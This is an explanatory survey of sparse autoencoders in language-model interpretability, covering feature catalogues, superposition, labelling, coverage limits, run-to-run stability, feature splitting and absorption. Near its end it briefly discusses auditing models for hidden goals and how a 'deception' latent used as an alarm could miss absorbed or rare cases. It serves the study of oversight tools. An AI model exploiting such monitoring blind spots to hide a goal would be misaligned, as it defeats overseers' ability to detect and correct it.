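# Sparse autoencoder feature catalogues and the organisation of features in language models

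## What a sparse autoencoder does and what its feature list leaves unsaid

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name. One part may respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to misspelt words. Since about 2023, interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have used the method to compile lists of such parts, the longest of which have millions of entries. Inside the model, some of these parts lie close together, some look like fragments of a single thing, and some activate others. Researchers still dispute how much of this organisation the lists capture and what explains it.

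### Activation vectors, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Most current language models are transformers, and the activation vector that researchers study most in them is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a shared channel between the model's components.

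Reading an activation vector one number at a time mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers usually look instead for directions, which are fixed patterns across many of the numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents concepts as directions that add together. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) split the hypothesis into two claims, that the vector for several concepts is the sum of their separate vectors and that the length of each vector gives the intensity of its concept. They say that the evidence favours a weak version, in which some concepts work this way, and that the strong version, in which all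 concepts do, is false for some models.

In what follows, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents. There are probably far more features than there are numbers in the vector, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap a little. This causes interference, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the amount of interference depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is rare, two with overlapping directions are seldom active at the same time.

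### The autoencoder in formulas

One activation vector x goes in, and an approximate copy x̂ comes out. Between them sits a much longer list of numbers, f₁ to fₙ, nearly all of them zero. Each place in that list is a latent. The encoder computes the latents from the input:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

Here E is a matrix with one row per latent, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input as a weighted sum:

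x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and the full set of these directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts E, b, c and the directions over billions of activation vectors so as to make the following loss small on average, in the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet:

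‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The left-hand part is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand part is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce it without changing the output, by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching every dᵢ to match. After training, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token on average, even in a dictionary of 34 million.

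In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the sparsity penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. The loss is then the reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.

Many papers call the latents "features", but the terms are worth distinguishing. A latent is something the autoencoder has learned, and it may not correspond to a feature, which is something the model has.

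### Three directions in a plane

Shi and colleagues give the example of a model whose activation vector has only two entries but which represents three features, along directions of length 1 set 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of these directions have an inner product of −0.5, which is a large overlap, but no arrangement of three such directions in two dimensions has a smaller total squared overlap. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs add up to at least n(n − m)/m. Here that minimum is 1.5, and the six pairs, at 0.25 each, reach it exactly.

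Suppose the autoencoder has found the three directions, also uses them as encoder rows, and has no offsets. If feature 1 is present at strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). The encoder's three readings are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative readings, which are pure interference, to zero, so the latents are (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), which matches the activation vector exactly.

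If feature 2 is also present, at strength 1, the activation vector is 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87), and the readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The latents are then (1.5, 0, 0), which omits feature 2 and gives feature 1 a strength of 1.5 instead of 2. Better encoder weights cannot fix this for every pair. To read feature 1 correctly alongside either of the others, an encoder row would need an inner product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with both d₂ and d₃. This is impossible because the three directions sum to zero, so the three inner products must also sum to zero. When all three features are present at equal strength, the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

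The codes (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1) and (4, 3, 2) all rebuild the vector (1.5, 0.87) perfectly, so reconstruction alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. The sparsity penalty favours (2, 1, 0) because it has the smallest total. A slower method that searched through possible codes would therefore recover both features, whereas the one-step encoder loses one. Bricken and colleagues considered such methods but chose the weaker encoder, partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model's own layers cannot read from the activations.

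The penalty also shrinks the latents' values. With λ = 0.4 and the input (2, 0), the loss is lowest when latent 1 is 1.8 instead of 2, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the slightly worse reconstruction. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason for fixing k, the number of active latents.

### How a latent gets its label

Training produces only numbers, so researchers have to label the latents afterwards. They run a large body of text through the model and the autoencoder and collect the passages on which each latent is most active. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages for each latent they discuss, and the passages for one latent repeatedly mention the Golden Gate Bridge. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two simpler cases. A latent that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to stand for mathematics, and one that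 fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" seems to stand for typing errors.

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the labelling model is given ten documents that activate the latent, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten that do not, and must infer the difference. A second language model may then grade the label. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a description fitted the text on which the latent fired, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). A feature catalogue is a dictionary with such labels and example passages attached.

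Labels made this way tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues recall a case from earlier work in which a unit fired only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" still earned a high score. Kim and colleagues object that language models are grading labels written by language models, with no independent answer to check against. They also point to a fault that grading one latent at a time cannot catch. Two latents may split the vocabulary of mathematics between them arbitrarily, yet each will look like a good mathematics latent when graded alone, and a catalogue does not record how the two relate.

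### What the training objective leaves open

Renumbering a sparse autoencoder's latents doesn't change its loss. If latent 5 becomes latent 9,000 and keeps its encoder row, offset and decoder direction, the decoder and the penalty still add up the same terms in a different order. A latent's position in the list therefore carries no information, and two latents are adjacent in a catalogue only by chance.

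No term in the loss rewards a relation between two latents. The sparsity penalty is a sum of separate terms, one per latent. Expanding the squared reconstruction error gives a term 2fᵢfⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ) for each pair of latents i and j, which depends on the angle between their directions, but this term is zero on any input where either latent is off. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" will rarely fire on the same token, so the angle between their directions barely affects the loss. Training fits each direction to best reconstruct the activation vectors on which its own latent fires. If the weekday directions form a pattern, it comes from the model's activations rather than from the autoencoder's training objective.

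The angles between directions are still constrained. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition that a dictionary must meet at a training optimum. The overlaps between one latent's direction and all the others must fall inside a region that depends on how the other latents behave on inputs where that latent is inactive. Patterns of joint firing therefore limit the angles indirectly. This gives researchers some reason to study the angles in a trained dictionary, though the condition only narrows the possible arrangements and does not explain a particular one.

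Lowering the loss does not help recover the missing relations. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could give every possible activation vector its own latent. Reconstruction would be perfect and sparsity maximal, but the dictionary would have no structure. Even the individual directions are uncertain in practice. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that, under classical theorems, the dictionary is unique up to relabelling and rescaling when the active sets are truly sparse and well spread. Network activations break those conditions because features occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that no method that only reconstructs activations can distinguish two features that always appear together.

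Sharkey and colleagues list this among the open problems of the field. They argue that breaking activations into single directions is reasonable only if the activations are like "a bag of features", a collection with no internal structure. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* describes a thought experiment in which the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly, every label is exact, and someone builds a copy of the activation space from the catalogue alone. In the copy, the same features are active on the same texts, but their directions are placed at random, nearly at right angles. This loses information, because in the original the days of the week lie on a circle in order. Including the decoder matrix would restore the circle, but the catalogue was meant to replace that matrix of unexplained numbers. One reader objected to the post's concession that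 correlations between features might be enough to determine the structure that matters, arguing that the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves. That seems right, and it means that the catalogue can capture this structure only if it includes most of the geometry.

The bag picture also predicts that adding a feature should not remove any others. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun in a sentence such as "This is a shovel" with those active on the same noun after one to five compatible adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the shovel latents should have stayed active. Typically 20 to 60 per cent of them turned off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. Wide enough autoencoders had passed the same kind of test on artificial data built from known directions. Bolik and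 colleagues doubt that interference is large enough to explain the losses. They also doubt that the main cause is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific one has taken over, because autoencoders designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern. In the middle layers, roughly 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them. The test shows that the set of active latents for a phrase is not simply the union of the sets for its words, but it covers only adjectives before nouns and does not settle whether the instability comes from the model or the autoencoder.

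### What "organisation" can mean

Complaints that catalogues lack organisation run together at least three questions, and an answer to one need not help with the others.

One thing the feature list omits is where the directions lie relative to one another. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether understanding a network requires only local geometry, meaning how a feature relates to its near neighbours, or the relations of all features to all others. If local geometry is enough, a bag of features with some notes on neighbourhoods may be workable. If not, they think current methods may face a fundamental problem.

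The feature list also doesn't show which latents together form one larger unit, and the angles between their directions aren't enough to work this out. The three directions in the plane, for example, could belong to three unrelated features that share two dimensions because there isn't room for each to have its own. Activations with only one feature present would then lie along three separate rays. The directions could also come from a single quantity whose activations run all the way round a circle, with each latent covering a third of it. The decoder directions could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the activations between the directions or at which latents fire together. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* compares the latents in the circular case to the blind men of the proverb, each touching a different part of the elephant.

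The last question is how features affect one another while the model computes. Two latents with similar directions can have different effects, and two with perpendicular directions can have a joint effect if a later layer combines them. An autoencoder trained at one layer gets no information about these effects. Bricken and colleagues note that their training does not use a direction's effect on the model's output, so they could use those effects afterwards as an independent check. Sharkey and colleagues point out that activations pass through the network's mechanisms, but a dictionary of activations does not describe those mechanisms, which are in the weights and the nonlinear steps.

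## How large the feature catalogues are, what they miss and how they are used

Any study of how features are arranged has to start from the latents in a particular dictionary. Dictionaries have grown considerably since 2023, but they still leave out much of what the models represent, and rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

### From one layer to whole families of models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a single-layer transformer. Eight months later, in May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. They called a latent dead if it stayed at zero throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. In the smallest dictionary 2 per cent of latents were dead, compared with 35 per cent in the 4-million dictionary and 65 per cent in the largest. Increasing the dictionary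 size from 4 to 34 million latents therefore raised the number of working latents only about fourfold, to 12 million.

Gao and colleagues largely solved the problem of dead latents the same year. Their biggest dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million latents, of which 7 per cent were dead, so it had more working latents than the Claude dictionary, which was twice as large. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and trained dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Without such measures, up to 90 per cent of the latents died.

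Later public releases have narrower dictionaries but far more of them, because each layer gets its own. Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024) has more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) has 256 for Llama 3.1 8B, in two sizes at each of four positions in all 32 layers. Together these 256 have about 21 million latents but represent fewer distinct concepts. When McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) tried to pool latents from several layers in *Gemma Scope 2*, they kept getting near-duplicates. *Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For most users, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a dictionary of about 262,000 latents with 30 to 60 active.

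In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope*, which covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with sparse autoencoders. The published widths and layer counts imply a total of 544 autoencoders and about 37 million latents.

| Model and date of release | Latents in one dictionary | Active per token | Dead or inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 on average | 2%, 35% and 65% |
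| GPT-4, 2024 | up to 16 million | fixed in advance; 32 to 512 in scaling tests | 7% in the largest |
| Gemma 2, 2024 | 16,000 to 1 million | varies | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, October 2024 | 32,000 and 128,000 | about 50 | about 10% |
| Gemma 3, 2025 | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | – |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, May 2026 | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | negligible |

The figures in the last column can't be ranked fairly because they come from samples of different sizes. The count by He and colleagues treated a latent as inactive if it did not fire in 100,000 tokens, while the Claude and GPT-4 figures used 10 million tokens. A working latent for something that appears once in a million tokens would probably be counted as inactive in the smaller sample and active in the larger one.

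### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton and colleagues checked whether the Claude dictionaries covered particular concepts by running a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" through the model and taking the five most active latents on the last token. A language model labelled these latents, and a person judged whether any label identified the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary.

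They then repeated the search with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. Whether a concept had its own latent was closely tied to how often its name occurred in ordinary text. Elements mentioned often almost always had one, unlike those mentioned rarely. In a dictionary with N working latents, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below one mention in N tokens, or roughly one in 12 million for the largest dictionary. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by N, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for all three dictionaries.

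If the rule holds at larger sizes, a dictionary needs about a billion working latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, far more than any dictionary in the table has. The measurement is rough, since a text search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. The autoencoders were also trained on much the same mixture of text as Claude, so the measurement can't show whether a concept lacks a latent because the model barely represents it or because it was rare in the autoencoder's training data. A dictionary can also capture a concept without giving it its own latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

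Wider dictionaries add concepts. He et al. found a latent for Brexit in their larger dictionary, while its nearest match in the smaller one covered historical movements in general. However, some of the added latents come from broad latents splitting into narrower ones.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check a catalogue against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present at a time. They tested four autoencoder designs, matching the number of latents and the target number of active latents to these figures. When some directions were far more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, which would normally be considered a decent reconstruction. However, three of them recovered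 only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth, the fixed-k design of Gao and colleagues, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common ones.

This agrees with what happened in Claude, and it shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well even when its dictionary is largely wrong. The percentages probably don't carry over to language models. Having 20 features active at once in 100 dimensions is much more crowded than the 50 active latents that Llama Scope uses in 4,096 dimensions, although the number of features really present in a language model is unknown. The results also depend heavily on the autoencoder's design. When every direction was equally common, the fixed-k autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while one of the others recovered three out of 3,200.

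### Running a model on its reconstruction

A more practical way to measure what a dictionary leaves out is to replace the activation vector x with the reconstruction x̂ while the model runs and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. In 2024, Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and their 16-million-latent dictionary. The prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

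The same dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, which sounds far better. That measure is

fidelity = 1 − (loss with x̂ − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "loss with zeros" is the loss after someone sets the whole activation vector to zero. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, so the denominator is huge and almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12. A fidelity of 98.2 per cent then still leaves an increase of 0.18, which for a language model is a lot. Comparing against a smaller training budget seems the more honest measure, and for a catalogue that is supposed to describe GPT-4 the result is poor.

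The results for Llama are similar. When He and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 15 of the base model with reconstructions from their larger dictionary, the loss rose by 0.162. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token falls by about 15 per cent. In the version of Llama tuned to follow instructions, the loss rose by only 0.090. They warn against reading this as a better fit, since the chat data may be easier to predict from damaged activations.

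These tests replace one layer and use the latents' exact values, whereas a catalogue offers labels, which contain less information. Gao and colleagues tried to measure how much is lost by using descriptions instead of exact values in the small model GPT-2. They described each latent by the short word patterns that activate it, predicted its activation from those patterns alone, and ran the model with the predicted values. At best, the model did better than one that predicts each word from only the previous word, but most of what the latents contributed was lost. These patterns are cruder than an English sentence, so the result underestimates what labels can convey, but it suggests that a dictionary can reconstruct activations much better than its labels can explain them.

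### The reconstruction error

The part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, x − x̂, is called "dark matter". A larger dictionary should capture it if it consists of features that the current dictionary is too small to include, but may not help if it is something else.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found evidence that most of the error is of the first kind. A linear probe (a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector) can predict the error's squared length, which is odd because a vector's squared length is not normally a linear function of the vector. This can happen if the error is a sum of a few missing directions at right angles to one another, each with a usual strength when present. For example, if y₁ usually has strength 2 and y₂ usually has strength 3, an error of 2y₁ + 3y₂ has a squared length of 4 + 9 = 13, and an error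 of 2y₁ alone has a squared length of 4. The probe a = 2y₁ + 3y₂ has inner products of 13 and 4 with these two errors. The same weights work in both cases because each direction contributes the square of its usual strength whenever it appears.

The prediction is only approximate when the strengths vary or the directions overlap. The paper tested it by training a probe on the reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known, nearly perpendicular directions. The probe was close to the weighted sum of those directions.

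The prediction gets worse for larger autoencoders. The paper's explanation is that they have already learned more of the sparse features, so a greater share of the remaining error is either a dense component, present on most tokens, or introduced by the autoencoder itself. Wider dictionaries will therefore find more features in much of the dark matter, but extra width will help less and less with the rest.

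Gao and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from their scaling curves. The reconstruction error for GPT-4 fell steadily as they used more compute, but a curve with a floor fitted the results much better. The floor was about 9 per cent of the error made by always guessing the average activation. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise or some other kind of structure. One curved representation could also take up many latents, so a growing dictionary would add new concepts more slowly. The floor is an extrapolation, and another method could have a different floor.

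### Good labels on untrained networks

Catalogue makers usually measure quality by how well the labels predict where the latents activate. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how informative these scores are by training sparse autoencoders on untrained language models.

One study replaced the weights of the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. One version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and another randomised those too. A third used the models as they were before training. As a control, the study fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so repeated tokens had different inputs. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. It was then shown passages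 with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the latent fired on those tokens.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores from trained and random networks overlapped, and the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored somewhat worse than the trained ones. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

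The examples help explain how a random network can do so well. A latent from an untrained Pythia fired on "papers", and its label accurately described written documents such as academic papers. The model doesn't need to learn anything for this to happen. As long as each token has a consistent vector, a random layer preserves enough of it for an autoencoder to recover. Some labels also made their latents sound more sophisticated than they were. One latent from a fully random network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the labelling model described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

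Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they counted the distinct tokens that activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some that responded to many different tokens still had good labels. In random models, latents in every layer mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. A high label score is therefore evidence that a latent fires in a describable pattern, but not that the model learned the pattern or uses it. A catalogue's average score may also largely reflect latents for single words. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not show that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

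Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on a trained model, Gemma 2 2B, with parts of each autoencoder frozen at random values. These scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact without disturbing others. They conclude that passing the standard tests does not show that an autoencoder's dictionary is meaningful.

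That conclusion seems right, but the restricted autoencoders were only partly random. Freezing either the encoder or the decoder leaves the other free to learn. The mildest restriction kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. A direction of length 1 that meets this limit can still have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to the start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions hardly overlap, a component that large is ample for responding to a concept. The near-tie is a serious problem for any work that interprets exact decoder directions, such as studies of feature geometry.

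### Simple probes, changed priorities and current uses

If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a linear probe is the obvious alternative to a catalogue. The probe is trained on labelled examples of that concept and can use the whole activation vector, including whatever the autoencoder drops. Some early comparisons left probes out. In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested single latents on 61 classification tasks and found that they outperformed single entries of the residual stream, which are a much weaker baseline than a probe.

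Sparse autoencoders did badly in the comparisons of 2025. Reviewing these results, Korznikov and colleagues list two papers in which autoencoders generalised poorly across tasks and two in which they fell short in practical applications. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites a conference paper whose title includes the words "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

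By September 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had changed its priorities. McDougall and colleagues write that over the past year they had become "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". They wanted work on debugging strange behaviour in real models and on tracing large circuits, the chains of components that produce an output. They also asked other researchers to find tasks for comparing autoencoders with simple baselines. The team had not abandoned the method, and released its largest suite in the same paper.

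A catalogue's remaining advantage is that nobody has to name the concept in advance. *Qwen-Scope* describes the usual procedure. A researcher collects texts that show some behaviour and texts that don't, compares the average value of every latent across the two sets, and reads the labels of those that differ most. These are hypotheses, and the researcher can test one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction d to the activation vector h:

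h′ = h + αd

In one example, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The most active latents on the faulty answer included one for Chinese text, and suppressing it with a negative α removed the Chinese. This links the latent to the fault, but an ordinary probe might have found a direction that works as well.

The Qwen team also used latents in building models. During fine-tuning, they penalised language latents to discourage the model from mixing languages. They also used repetition latents to generate bad examples for reinforcement learning, since these would otherwise be too rare to learn from. To compare two benchmarks, they measured how much the sets of latents activated by each benchmark's questions overlap. *Follow the Features* (November 2026) uses latents in instruction tuning, aiming to reduce the data needed.

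Circuit research uses latents as its units, which makes large catalogues a burden. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used one narrow Gemma Scope dictionary for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a total of 425,984 latents. About 10,700 to 31,100 latents changed value between a prompt and an altered copy of it, and each was a candidate for the circuit.

Auditing a model for hidden faults is the most ambitious use. Google DeepMind (2025) presented Gemma Scope 2 as a tool to "better audit and debug AI agents", and McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether autoencoders can reveal that a model is pursuing a hidden goal. A latent that fires on deception gives an auditor something to investigate, but finding no such latent is weak evidence that the model is safe. Concepts that seldom appear in the autoencoder's training text are the least likely to have a latent, and these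 may well include behaviours that a model shows only in unusual circumstances.

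## Whether different sparse autoencoders find the same features

A map of a dictionary is worth making only if a second autoencoder trained on the same model would produce much the same map. If the latents change with the random seed or when the dictionary doubles in size, part of their arrangement comes from the autoencoder. An explanation of why two latents lie close together might then apply to only one training run.

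### Changing only the random seed

Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed, using the same layer of the same model and the same text in the same order. A latent's position in the list is arbitrary, so they matched the latents of two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, whereas unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

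Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, trained on the small model Pythia 160M with different random seeds, shared 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, they shared 30 per cent. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in another dictionary fired on fragments inside longer words. A catalogue made from one run therefore lacks some interpretable latents that another run would have found.

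The share of features that sparse autoencoders have in common depends heavily on how they are built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and with more latents active at once, and more overlap after longer training. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty agreed better than those with a fixed number of active latents. Estimates also vary widely between studies. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports an overlap of 1.1 to 3.9 per cent for models including Gemma 3 and Llama, counting only pairs in which each latent is the other's nearest neighbour. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a latent from one had on average a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another. They compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test.

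Short training may explain some of the lowest figures. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. In a design that fixes the average number of active latents, 2 per cent of latents were shared after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. In the penalty-based design, the share rose from 28 to 47 per cent. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so a researcher who tracked only reconstruction error would stop training long before the dictionary had settled. These shares may also be higher than they would be if the runs had started from different random weights. In two of the three matched pairs the paper describes, the latent has the same position in both lists,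 which is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same weights.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that most latents in their dictionaries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents, which rarely reappeared, fired less often than the stable ones, and their labels tended to describe spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their labels, against 11 per cent for stable latents. Removing a set of stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

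The unstable latents still had a shared structure. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary did nearly as well on another, and the directions spanned much the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often produce different axes for the same subspace. Its effective dimension is about 60 per cent of that of the whole space, so the finding locates the ambiguity only roughly. Still, it suggests that studies of how features are organised can trust the common latents and should treat the rarer ones in groups. Concepts that lie on a curve are another likely source of ambiguity, since many sets of directions can cover a curve equally well.

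### How splitting and absorption happen

Changing the size of a dictionary alters the latents in a more regular way. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one for its letters, one for its digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This replacement of one latent by several more specific ones is called feature splitting.

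The sparsity penalty discourages a larger dictionary from keeping the general latent alongside the narrow ones, although this is possible in principle. Suppose the model represents base64 and "this character is a digit" along perpendicular unit directions p and q. On a digit, the activation vector is p + q. Separate latents for p and q would each have the value 1, so the penalty would be 2. A single latent in the direction of p + q, scaled to length 1, reconstructs the same vector with a value of √2 (about 1.41). Under a fixed k, it also uses only one of the k active latents instead of two. Once the dictionary has a combined latent for every kind of base64, the general latent has nothing left to reconstruct.

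The same pressure can also cause absorption, in which the general latent survives but fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in a Gemma Scope dictionary that fires on nearly every word starting with S in a test prompt, but not on "short". Another latent, which responds to "short" and its variants, fires on that word instead. Its decoder direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, so that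 small component was carrying the first-letter information.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When all four occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered each one. They then let feature 1 occur only together with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 came to combine the directions of both features. The other two latents were unaffected. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested. A "deception" latent used as an alarm could therefore miss cases that a narrower latent has absorbed.

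Splitting and absorption are not evidence that the language model lacks the general concept. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* proves that, at an optimum of the penalised loss, no latent fires only when another particular latent does. A dictionary with "dog" and "labrador" latents violates this condition unless their directions are identical. Splitting removes the conflict by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed, and absorption removes it by making "dog" fire only for dogs whose breed has no latent. A check of about 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 autoencoder found no violations on the kind of text used in training.

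The same autoencoder did violate the condition on French Wikipedia, where a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" was. Whether one latent falls under another can therefore depend on the text a researcher uses.

### Stitching dictionaries together and taking latents apart

Splitting would be harmless if larger dictionaries only refined the features in smaller ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger idea that some dictionary size yields units that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from one to another, a procedure they call stitching.

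The clearest counts come from *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a forum post by Bussmann and Leask. They inserted the 1,536 latents of the second-smallest dictionary one at a time into the smallest. Of these, 657 had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every latent already there, and 628 of the 657 reduced the reconstruction error. One fired on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of 0.35. Inserting all 657 together cut the error by almost 10 per cent. Of the 879 latents with a similarity above 0.7, 598 increased the error, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice. The other 281 reduced it, so 0.7 is a rough boundary, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. The result nevertheless shows that the smaller dictionary lacks some information, rather than only describing it more coarsely.

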